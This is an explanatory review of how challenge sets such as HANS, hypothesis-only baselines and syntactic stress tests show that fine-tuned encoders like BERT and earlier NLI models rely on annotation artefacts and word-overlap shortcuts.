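# Challenge sets and the failure of fine-tuned encoders to generalise to new domains and changed syntax

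## What is a fine-tuned encoder, and what does a challenge set test?

An encoder is a model that turns a text into lists of numbers, called vectors, representing each word in the context of the words on both sides of it. A fine-tuned encoder has had general training on a large body of plain text, then further training on labelled examples of a single task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After 2018 this became a standard way to build a program that classifies text, and the resulting models scored very well. A challenge set is a test that researchers build to check one hypothesis about what a model can do, or about which shortcut it uses. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), wrote that challenge sets had by then shown a "limited ability to generalize to out-of-domain data and across syntactic perturbations",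 meaning that the models did worse on text from a new source and on sentences whose grammar someone had altered.

### From plain text to a classifier

The best-known encoder is Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). It first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. In the smaller version, each token starts out as a vector of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is and its position in the text. Each of twelve layers then recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the input. By the last layer, "bank" in a sentence about a river has a different vector from "bank" in a sentence about a loan. The layers' calculations depend on 110 million adjustable numbers, called weights. The larger version has 24 layers and 340 million weights. Training involves running an example through the model, comparing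 the output with the right answer, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

In the first round of training, called pretraining, the right answers come from the text itself. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, and picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. If the chosen word is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model sees a blank in its place 80% of the time, a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and the original word the remaining 10%. The correct output is always "hairy". They did not use blanks every time because blanks never occur during fine-tuning. The mixture also means that the model can't tell from the input which words it will have to predict or which are random, so it has to keep a usable vector for every word. Nobody labels the nouns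 and verbs, so the model learns any grammar it does because grammar helps it predict the chosen words.

Pretraining includes a second task. The model receives two passages joined into one input and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, as it does in half the examples, or came from somewhere else. The designers put a special classification marker at the start of every input for this task. The marker's final vector, like every other token's, depends on the whole input, and the model makes its prediction from that vector alone.

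Fine-tuning reuses it. Call the marker's final vector $C$. For a task with $K$ possible labels, the engineer adds a single new layer, a table $W$ with $K$ rows of 768 weights, and computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top}).$$

The product gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With three labels, this adds 2,304 weights, which start at random values, to the 110 million already in the model. Training then adjusts all the weights, old and new, over a few passes through the labelled examples, called epochs. Devlin and colleagues used three epochs for each task in GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests, and recommend two to four in general. Fine-tuning takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, whereas pretraining the smaller model took four days on four of them.

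Fine-tuning reduces only the encoder's error in predicting the labels of the training examples. If a crude rule gives the same labels as the real rule on nearly all of those examples, very little in the procedure favours the real rule.

### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence about such crude rules comes from natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the pair as entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives an example of each label from MNLI, one of the two large datasets for the task.

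| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him. | She turned to him. | entailment |
| You outwitted me. | You have never outwitted me. | contradiction |
| okay well i live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton. | neutral |

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) uses natural language inference (NLI) as a benchmark because, it argues, the only hard part of the task is representing well what sentences mean, including quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity. That is true only if the dataset offers no easier way to get the right label, so it matters how people wrote the sentences.

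Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to build SNLI, the older dataset (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*). Each worker saw the caption of a photograph but not the photograph itself, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the sample answers "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). The original caption became the premise and the new ones became hypotheses, already labelled. This produced 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four other workers each chose a label, and in 98% of those cases at least three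 of the five labels agreed.

MNLI was built with the same method as SNLI but has more varied premises. SNLI's premises are captions, which describe concrete scenes in short sentences, and Williams and colleagues report that by 2017 the best models were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on it. They took MNLI's premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction, and 387 workers helped to write and check 433,000 pairs. Always choosing the most common label gives 36.5% accuracy on the main MNLI test. The best model Williams and colleagues tried reached 72.3%, and the smaller version of BERT reached 84.6% a year later.

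Someone who writes false sentences for many premises is likely to fall into habits, such as adding "not" or putting the dogs on a couch. A habit that goes with one label leaves an annotation artefact, a pattern in the wording that a model can use to predict the label, sometimes even without the premise.

### Tests unlike the training data

Dataset builders usually produce the test examples in the same way as the training examples and hold them back from training. McCoy and colleagues say such a test measures in-distribution generalisation, because the examples are new but come from the same distribution. Any artefact in the training pairs is then likely to be in the test pairs too, so relying on it does not lower a model's score. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues point out that although several models have passed the human baselines on GLUE, this does not necessarily mean the models have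 mastered the language. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples produced by a different process.

The simplest way to test a model outside its training data is to use text from another source. MNLI includes such a test. Its training set covers only five of its ten genres. The "matched" test uses those five, and the "mismatched" test uses the rest, which include fundraising letters and the report of the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001. BERT's smaller version scores 83.4% on the mismatched test, about a point lower than on the matched test. The change from the training data is mild, though. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres under much the same instructions, so their habits carry over even where the subject matter does not.

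A test can also keep to everyday words and topics and remove the link between a surface feature and the label, by using examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Or researchers can take an existing example and edit it. Here one has to know whether the edit alters the correct answer. Consider the hypothesis "The lawyer had a visitor" with three versions of a premise:

| Edit | Premise | Correct label |
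|---|---|---|
| none | The doctor visited the lawyer. | entailment |
| active to passive | The lawyer was visited by the doctor. | entailment |
| subject and object swapped | The lawyer visited the doctor. | neutral |

Turning the premise into the passive is a label-preserving perturbation, while swapping its subject and object is a label-changing one. A model that ignores word order treats the original and both altered premises much alike, so it passes the passive test but fails the swap test. A model that relies on the exact form of the active sentence may do the reverse. Calling a model "robust to changes in syntax" therefore means little without specifying the kind of change.

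These departures overlap in practice. For example, swapping the subject and object edits a sentence and also creates pairs on which any shortcut based on shared words fails.

### The logic of a challenge set

Work on a challenge set starts with a guess about the shortcut that models use. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests several such guesses with a challenge set named HANS. One of the rules it tests is "if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, answer entailment". This rule may do rather well on ordinary data, because a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is often a shortened version of the premise.

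Suppose the shortcut gives the correct label for 95 of every 100 pairs to which it applies. On those pairs in a standard test, a model that follows the shortcut scores 95 and a model that has learned the real task scores 100. Mislabelled examples and ordinary model errors would hide this difference. A challenge set therefore collects pairs on which the two models disagree. For example, the shortcut predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", which it does not. On a set made up of such pairs, the model that follows the shortcut scores 0 and the model that has learned the task scores 100.

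But if "does not follow" were the right answer throughout, a model that always gave that answer would also score 100. So the set needs a second half, with the same vocabulary and similar sentence structure, on which the shortcut gives the right answer. A model using the shortcut should then score near 0 on the first half and near 100 on the second, while a model guessing between the two answers would score about 50 on both. Plain words and short sentences also make it less likely that a rare word causes a failure. Even a large gap between the halves is not fully conclusive, because a different shortcut might give the same answers on the same pairs.

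*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) surveys several ways to produce the examples. Sets written by hand typically contain hundreds of examples. A program that fills word lists into a template, such as "The NOUN VERB the NOUN", can produce many thousands and gives close control over vocabulary, but the sentences sound less natural. Other researchers start from an existing dataset; two groups took SNLI pairs, replaced single words with synonyms, antonyms or more general terms, and checked the results by hand. Belinkov and Glass caution that whether a system should do well on specially chosen cases depends on its intended use, and they suggest comparing its scores with human performance on the same task.

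### Test suites before neural models

Challenge sets are much older than BERT. In the 1990s developers of parsers, grammar checkers and translation systems used similar collections, called test suites, because ordinary text seldom isolates one construction at a time. *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes a European project that ran from December 1993 to March 1996 and produced about 5,000 items each for English, French and German, with a small vocabulary and one phenomenon per item. The project derived ungrammatical items from grammatical ones by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words ("He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw"), a method now called perturbation. FraCaS, a project on computational semantics from the same years, tested inference. *Using the Framework*, by Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), calls inference the best test of a system's semantic capacity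 and argues that a suite needs invalid inferences as well as valid ones, since it would otherwise be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating". MacCartney's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* counts 346 problems, 52% of which have the answer "yes". In some, the answer depends on a single word. If some delegates finished the survey on time, then some delegates finished the survey, but if no delegate finished the report on time, it does not follow that no delegate finished it. The practice then lapsed for a couple of decades, and Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced it. It returned around 2017 and 2018, mostly for NLI and machine translation, when neural models were approaching human scores and the standard tests could do little to distinguish between strong models. The newer sets usually test a few properties, whereas the suites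 of the 1990s aimed at exhaustive coverage.

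## What did the studies before BERT find?

Merchant and colleagues cite four papers for their remark about the limited generalisation of fine-tuned encoders. Only one of them, the 2019 paper by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen that introduced HANS, tested BERT. The other three date from 2018 and tested earlier models. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained classifiers that never saw the premise (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*). Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues looked for information about meaning in the sentence vectors produced by five existing models (*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*). Kim, Malon and Kadav swapped subjects and objects in inference examples (*Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*).

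None of these three papers measured how accuracy changes on ordinary text from a new source, so they do not support the remark's claim about out-of-domain data. Kim and colleagues come closest to supporting its claim about changed syntax, because one of their models was the first version of OpenAI's GPT, a pretrained network that was fine-tuned for the task. GPT is not an encoder in BERT's sense, since each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it. Elsewhere in their paper, Merchant and colleagues cite Poliak and colleagues for shortcuts and "word priors", which describes that work better.

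Except for GPT, the inference models of the time took only their word vectors from large bodies of text. A word had the same starting vector in every sentence, and the network that combined the words learned everything else from the labelled sentence pairs. InferSent, which appears in four of the studies below, reads each sentence word by word in both directions and condenses it into one vector, and a classifier compares the two vectors. ESIM also matches each word of one sentence with similar words in the other. Decomposable Attention matches words too, but ignores their order. A failure by one of these models is fairly weak evidence about BERT, because pretraining shapes every layer of BERT.

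### Guessing the label without the premise

Poliak and colleagues trained a version of InferSent that took only the hypothesis as input, without the premise. If the label depends on both sentences, such a model should do no better than always giving the dataset's most common label. They tested it on ten datasets. Workers had written the hypotheses for two of these, SNLI and MNLI. For five others, people had only judged pairs that a rule or a program put together. Programs had converted the last three from datasets for other tasks.

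| Dataset | What the pairs are | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | captions, with hypotheses by workers | 69 | 34 |
| MNLI (matched) | several genres, with hypotheses by workers | 56 | 35 |
| SciTail | school science answers and science texts | 67 | 60 |
| JOCI | machine-made common-sense statements | 63 | 57 |
| SICK | sentences expanded or simplified by rule | 57 | 57 |
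| MPE | four captions of a photo, one hypothesis | 42 | 42 |
| Add-one RTE | one adjective added or removed | 85 | 85 |
| SPR | properties of participants in an event | 87 | 65 |
| FN+ | one word replaced by a possible paraphrase | 61 | 57 |
| DPR | a pronoun replaced by a possible referent | 50 | 50 |

On six datasets, the model was more accurate than a baseline that always gives the most common label. It was twice as accurate as this baseline on SNLI, and on SPR it also beat the best published result of 80.6%. On the four datasets where it did not beat the baseline, it gave the most common label every time. Those four are the smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the model may have had too few examples to find any cues they contain.

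To find the cues, Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word $w$ and label $l$, how often the word goes with the label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w,l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}.$$

SNLI has three labels of nearly equal size, so an uninformative word should appear with each label about 33% of the time. "Nobody" appears with contradiction in all 52 of its occurrences, "sleeping" in 88% of 108, and "cat" in 84% of 49. "Tall" (93%) and "because" (83%) go with neutral, and "instrument" (90%) with entailment. In MPE, where the model gained nothing, most of the top words appear with one label between 50% and 70% of the time. "Sleeping" is common in SNLI's contradictions because the captions mostly describe people doing something, and a worker can contradict almost any activity by writing that the person is asleep. "Nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty" also make contradictions easy to write.

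Some cues come from grammar or general knowledge rather than single words. For FN+, a program made false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that has a different meaning, which often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read samples of 50 hypotheses. Of those the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed, so the model may have been detecting bad grammar. In SPR, a typical hypothesis states that some participant in an event was sentient, which general knowledge suggests is likely for "experts" and unlikely for "the campaign". Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias. Knowing that experts are sentient is part of understanding language, although it makes the premise unnecessary.

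Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got almost the same result with a cruder text classifier that uses only which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur. From the hypothesis alone, it reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI and, on MNLI, 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched). They trace some of the artefacts to the instructions given to SNLI's workers, which included sample captions for a photograph of two running dogs. The true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. The caption that might be true adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and clauses of cause or purpose came to be associated with neutral hypotheses. Cats are probably associated with contradiction because many of the photographs show dogs.

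Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many true captions by deleting words from the original. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that occur in the premise, against 0.2% of the rest. Since the three labels are about equally common, entailment is the right answer for roughly 96% of the hypotheses that use only premise words. A model that learned the overlap rule behind HANS would therefore lose very little accuracy on SNLI. Each cue word covers few examples, though. None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses.

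All this is a finding about datasets. The classifiers ignored the premise because their designers had removed it. A model that receives both sentences may or may not use the same cues, and the standard test can't show which. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into "easy" pairs, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. They then tested three full models on both (accuracy in %):

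| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI matched, easy | MNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

They conclude that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap of about 20 to 30 points fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too. A hypothesis that replaces "dog" with "animal" is easy partly because "animal" tends to go with entailment and partly because the inference is simple. The models also get well over a third of the hard pairs right, so they must be using some information from the premise.

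Removing the easy pairs does not solve the problem either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new artefact. The problem is how often the word appears with each label, not errors in individual pairs. Researchers still use classifiers that see only the hypothesis to check new data and methods. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from ELECTRA, a pretrained transformer, and trains it to predict the three labels.

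### One word changed, or a few words added

Changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as it should can help show what a full model relies on. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing a word or short phrase in the premise. For example, a man holding a saxophone became a man holding an electric guitar. This counts as a contradiction because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data. Three workers judged each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1% on the new pairs, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set.

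The models were much less accurate on these examples. Decomposable Attention fell from 84.7% on SNLI to 51.9%, ESIM from 87.9% to 65.6%, and a third model from 86.0% to 62.2%. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, kept 83.5%. The other models apparently lacked knowledge of particular words, having learned about them only one word pair at a time. ESIM was right 98.5% of the time when a pair such as "red" and "blue" had appeared in at least 100 contradictions during training, but only 40.2% of the time when the pair had never appeared in one.

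Overall accuracy on this set can mislead, because 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, better than every system Glockner and colleagues tried, so they warn against using the set as a main test. Accuracy by word type is more informative. ESIM scored 99.7% on synonyms, where the right answer is entailment, but 21.0% on ordinal numbers such as "fifth" and "16th", where the right answer is contradiction. A model that answers "entailment" whenever nearly all the words match would also do well on synonyms and badly on ordinal numbers.

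Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, read 100 errors by the best sentence encoder on MNLI and judged that word overlap caused 29% of them and negation words 13%. They built automatic tests from this list of causes. One adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". Both additions are always true, so the correct label stays the same. People reading examples with the first addition still gave the original label 91% of the time. The same encoder's accuracy dropped from 74.2% on MNLI to 47.2% with the first addition and 39.5% with the second. Misspelling a single word in the hypothesis reduced it to 51.1%.

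Naik and colleagues found that wrong answers of "neutral" increased, and they suspect that the additional words caused this by making the two sentences look less alike. For InferSent, wrong "neutral" answers went from 35% of all errors on MNLI to 86% after the addition of "and true is true". Wrong answers of "contradiction" did not increase, so the word "not", which often marks a contradiction, does not seem to explain the lowest of these three scores.

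Their antonym test instead keeps the two sentences almost identical, replacing one word with its opposite ("I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story"). The six models scored between 6% and 36%, and about 86% of their errors were answers of "entailment". Some of the labels are doubtful, since at least two of three annotators agreed that the pair was a contradiction in only 86% of a sample, but that can't account for scores so low. The models tended towards entailment when the sentences shared more words and towards neutral when they shared fewer, whatever the sentences meant.

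### What a frozen sentence vector contains

A model that relies on shared words makes little use of their order. Ettinger and colleagues examined whether a sentence's vector encodes who did what to whom in a form that is easy to extract. They wrote a program that generates sentences from a specified event, grammar and set of permitted words, and records each sentence's meaning. It can express one event in many forms, such as "the professor helped the student", "the student was helped by the professor", or a longer sentence with the same event in a relative clause. All the nouns refer to people and all the verbs describe things that any of those people could do, so plausibility gives no clue to who did what.

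Each test question combines a sentence's vector with one or two words. The semantic role questions are about whether a given noun is the agent of a given verb, meaning the one who performs the action. The negation questions are about whether a given verb is negated in a sentence with two verbs and one "not". The generator puts adverbs before the verbs ("not really, actually helping"), because otherwise a verb right after "not" would always be the negated one. Simpler questions cover which words the sentence contains and whether the noun comes before the verb. A small neural network with one hidden layer learns from 4,000 examples and is tested on 1,000 new ones, where guessing would score 50%.

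Several controls guard against shortcuts. The noun-verb combinations in the semantic-role test never occur in its training examples, so the network can't memorise that professors are helpers. Ettinger and colleagues also repeated the tests with random vectors in place of the sentence vectors, then in place of the given words, and accuracy fell to chance both times. The most useful control is a model that averages a sentence's word vectors. Averaging discards word order, so this model should score at chance on role and negation. If it scored higher, the choice of words would be enough to predict the answer.

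| Sentence encoder | How it was trained | Both words present? | Noun before verb? | Agent? | Negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | on words in context | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| SDAE | to restore a corrupted sentence | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | to predict the neighbouring sentences | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | the same | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
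| InferSent | on SNLI | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The averaged vectors perform as expected, apart from a slight bias in the order question. Most of the other encoders appear to handle negation well, though Ettinger and colleagues suspect that they have only learned to link "not" with the next verb, which is enough for these sentences. No encoder scores above 64% on the agent question. InferSent is at chance, although its vectors retain quite a lot of information about which word came first. Word order alone does not identify the agent, because the agent comes first in an active sentence and last in a passive one.

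Glockner and Naik used behavioural tests, which check a model's answers on the task it was trained for. These scores instead come from a probe, a second network that learns to extract information from the encoder's vectors while the encoder's weights stay frozen. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but a model built on them may still not use it to decide entailment. Failure shows only that a simple network couldn't extract the information from 4,000 examples, and a more powerful one might. The scores don't measure how well a fine-tuned model generalises, because nobody fine-tuned these encoders for the questions. They also don't carry over directly to BERT, which reads premise and hypothesis together, whereas InferSent encodes each as a separate vector.

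### The same words in a different order

Behavioural evidence agrees with the probe, at least for InferSent. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) built sentence pairs from comparisons. As a premise, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails itself and contradicts "The man is more cheerful than the woman", though the two hypotheses contain the same words. Two other types add "less" or "not", with 14,670 pairs of each type. InferSent scored 50.4% on the reordered pairs, 50.4% on those with "less" and 45.2% on those with "not".

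The model mostly answered "entailment" when both sentences had the same words, and leaned towards "contradiction" when they differed by "less" or "not". Dasgupta and colleagues found that both habits help on SNLI. Among the 1,000 training pairs with the most shared words, only 8.5% are contradictions, compared with a third overall. Of the pairs that contain a negation, 58% are contradictions.

InferSent may have been able to handle word order, but its training data had never required it to. Training the model on some of the test material would test this. If it then succeeds, the original training data were at fault, and if it still fails, the model may be unable to learn the pattern. Dasgupta and colleagues added 40,000 comparison pairs to SNLI and retrained InferSent from scratch. It then got more than 99% of new comparisons right, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at about 85%. Training the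 model already trained on SNLI on comparisons alone worked just as well for comparisons, but cut its SNLI accuracy to 56.4%. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to expose weaknesses in inference models, describes a later method based on the same idea of training on test material.

The new comparisons use the same few sentence frames as the training comparisons, with different words in the slots, so the result shows that the network can represent this use of word order. It is less clear how far such learning generalises, and an experiment by Naik and colleagues suggests it may not generalise far. They retrained a simple recurrent model on examples that end in "and false is not true". Its accuracy on examples with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to normal. When "green is not red" replaced the phrase, accuracy was 49.0%.

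Kim and colleagues applied the same approach to subjects and objects, and included a fine-tuned GPT among their models. Their program finds the main verb of an SNLI hypothesis, along with its subject and object, and rewrites the sentence in the passive. "A woman is using a large umbrella" becomes "A large umbrella is being used by a woman", and the label stays the same. If the original label was entailment, the program also produces a passive with the roles reversed, "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and labels it a contradiction. It skips verbs like "meet" and "kiss", for which swapping the subject and object makes no difference.

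SNLI's captions rarely name anyone, so Kim and colleagues used FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, for a second test. The program swaps two people's names to make a "person reversal". For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" is true, and the version with Lola and Lois swapped is again labelled a contradiction. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining with the new kind of example added. The person-reversal results come from separate copies of the models, trained on FEVER instead of SNLI.

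| Model | SNLI | Passives | Passive reversals | Person reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.6 → 85.2 | 83.0 → 73.3 | 1.1 → 50.4 | 4.3 → 14.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 → 87.8 | 80.8 → 86.7 | 1.4 → 98.3 | 2.9 → 62.3 |
| GPT, fine-tuned | 89.8 → 89.5 | 84.3 → 89.2 | 5.4 → 99.2 | 0.0 → 75.4 |

Before retraining, all three models handled the passive but failed almost completely on the reversals, as a model that ignores word order would. The scores may slightly overstate this failure, however. Leaving out verbs like "kiss" ensures that the premise does not entail the reversal, but it does not ensure that the two contradict each other. If a man is pushing a cyclist, the cyclist might also be pushing the man, so "neutral" would be a fair answer, but the program counts it as an error.

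Decomposable Attention can't learn to tell a passive from its reversal, because the two contain the same words and the model's output doesn't depend on word order. It must give both the same answer, and since their labels differ, it can be right about at most one of them. Before retraining, it was nearly always right about the passive. Retraining supplied equally good evidence for both labels, and afterwards the model got half the reversals right but more of the passives wrong. If it got about half of the entailed passives wrong, then to reach its overall 73.3% it needed roughly 84% on the others, which is about what it scores on SNLI. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a third test, on birth and death dates inserted into the premise. Retraining raised ESIM and GPT from about 30% to 97% and 99%, but Decomposable Attention reached only 47%.

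Most of the hypotheses in the passive reversals can be rejected without reading the premise because they describe something absurd, such as an umbrella using a woman. Kim and colleagues checked this with Poliak and colleagues' classifier, which sees only the hypothesis. After training on the enlarged SNLI, it got 95.98% of the passive reversals right. It could succeed where Decomposable Attention could not because it reads the words in order. The scores of 98% and 99% on passive reversals therefore don't show whether ESIM and GPT learned to compare the subject and object of the two sentences or learned that absurd statements are contradictions.

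Person reversals largely prevent a model from guessing the label from the hypothesis alone, since one name is usually as plausible as another in either position. The classifier that saw only the hypothesis got just 15.94% of them right after retraining. GPT's 75.4% is therefore better evidence than its 99.2% that a pretrained model can learn to use word order in this task. GPT learned from 3,154 added examples, less than 1% of its training data.

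The score of zero before retraining is harder to interpret. Contradictions make up only 2% of the FEVER training pairs, and Kim and colleagues gave them extra weight when training the other two models but not GPT. A bias against answering "contradiction" could therefore have contributed to the zero, along with any failure to use syntax. The test also had only 69 person reversals. GPT got none of them right before retraining and 52 after, and each example was worth about one and a half points.

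## How does the HANS test work, and how did BERT do on it?

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) covers 30 sentence patterns, whereas the tests in the previous section each covered a few constructions, such as comparisons, passives or swapped names. McCoy and colleagues built it in 2019 to find out whether inference models use three shortcuts, which they call heuristics, and ran it on BERT and older models.

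### Three nested rules

All three heuristics are rules for when to answer "entailment". The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words, in whatever order. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of words within it. The constituent heuristic is narrower and assumes that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit it contains, which in HANS always means a clause. Each rule is often right:

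| Heuristic | Pair on which it is right | Pair on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

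In the sentence about the senator, the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but don't form a unit. "The lawyer" belongs with "near", and the senator is the one who danced. "The actor slept" is a complete clause, but the "if" before it leaves open whether the actor slept.

The rules are nested, because any clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run uses only words from the premise. A model that follows the overlap rule will therefore answer "entailment" to all six pairs in the table. A model whose only fault is following the constituent rule would get only the last pair wrong.

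### What MNLI teaches about shared words

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules because the training data rarely contradict them. They counted how many pairs in MNLI's training set each rule applies to. The counts for a broader rule include those for the narrower ones, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | How often it is right |
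|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that crowdworkers may have reused the premise's words to save effort when writing true hypotheses, much as SNLI's workers seem to have done. Reusing those words is a much less obvious way to write a false hypothesis. Few people asked to write a false hypothesis for "Alice believes Mary is lying" would come up with "Alice believes Mary".

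Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weaker evidence against the overlap rule than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right with a second crude rule, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs in a training set of 392,702. One of them pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Getting all 128 wrong would lower a model's training accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

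McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, found some evidence that models do learn the negation rule. Their pilot study used premises such as "The Knights believed the story was awful" and hypotheses such as "The Knights believed the story". They generated 200 pairs from words and word combinations in MNLI, and kept the 88 that crowdworkers found sensible and judged not to be entailments. Five recurrent networks, which had scored between 61% and 75% on MNLI, got between 3% and 24% of these right. Most of the correct answers came on premises with an irrelevant negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen deleted the negation words, no network scored above 3%.

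The counts show that MNLI contains very few examples that would correct a model that already tends to follow the overlap rule. They don't prove that a model has to learn the rule, which applies to only 2,419 training pairs (0.6% of the total) and so is of little benefit in training. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for any inference dataset collected from crowdworkers this way, since pairs that contradict the rule are rare in MNLI even though its premises come from several genres.

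### Building the test

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, which makes 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all. One of the templates for the subsequence heuristic is

$$\text{The } N_1\ P \text{ the } N_2\ V. \;\rightarrow\; \text{The } N_2\ V.$$

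Filling in two nouns, a preposition and a verb gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The basic vocabulary has 16 nouns for people, each in the singular and plural, 16 verbs that take an object and 8 that don't.

The HANS pairs that test a broad rule never also fit a narrower one. In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis is not an unbroken run of the premise's words, and in the subsequence pairs, it is not a constituent of the premise. So if a model fails on the overlap pairs, the subsequence rule can't be the cause.

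McCoy and colleagues also guarded against two other explanations for a model's answers. One is that the model relies on plausibility, which was enough to identify most of Kim and colleagues' passive reversals. HANS takes its core vocabulary from Ettinger and colleagues, so "The lawyer visited the doctors" is as plausible as "The doctors visited the lawyer."

The other is unfamiliar grammar. A model must have learned that a whole clause can follow "believed" to recognise that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". Testing this would be unfair if the model had been trained only on examples of the verb with a simple object. For such pairs, McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant pattern in MNLI's training set.

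HANS merges MNLI's neutral and contradiction labels into one, non-entailment, which avoids the dispute over which of the two applies to the reversals of Kim and colleagues. Strictly, such reversals are neutral, but McCoy and colleagues note that someone who says that the actor "was helped by the judge" usually implies that the actor did not help the judge.

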